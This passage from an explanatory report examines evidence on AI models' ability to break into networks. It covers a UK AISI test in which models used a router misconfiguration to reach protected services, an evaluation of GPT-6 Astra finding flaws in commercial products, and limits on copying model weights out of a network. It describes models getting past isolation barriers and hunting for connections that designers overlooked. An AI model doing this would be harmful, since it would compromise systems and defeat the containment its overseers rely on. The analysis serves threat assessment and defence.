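A configuration error in a router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected services directly without getting through the outer barrier as AISI had intended. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can take over systems they can already reach than that they can cross a sound network boundary. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in its next version and test models from both outside and inside. Still, the experts who built this barrier had not noticed the error, and real barriers have configuration errors too.

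Zero Energy's simulated network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alerts, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects login secrets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The centre also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

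#### Which parts of the record have aged

Cases where the production environment held because the company caught the intruder early are the most outdated evidence, and a poor guide to what would happen now. JumpCloud noticed its compromised account within three days, and Cloudflare's barrier had to hold for ten days. An attacker that needs 15 hours could finish before either company reacted, unless its speed made it easier to notice.

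Intruders may also change their routes. They mostly relied on stolen logins and permitted connections, perhaps because these took less effort than finding unknown flaws in firewalls or HSMs. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63 per cent of the easy tasks, against 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 30 per cent of the medium ones, against 15 per cent. If flaws become easy to find, intruders may start to break through barriers they used to go around.

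States may not have to persuade or deceive an American company to get such a model. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, lagged on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI more recently said open-weight models could, in 2027, match the abilities seen in Zero Energy.

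The copying times still hold. A line of 100 kilobits per second takes five years to carry two terabytes, however capable the attacker is. But this limit applies only if the developer has found every connection out of the network, and these models are good at searching for connections that the network's designers overlooked.
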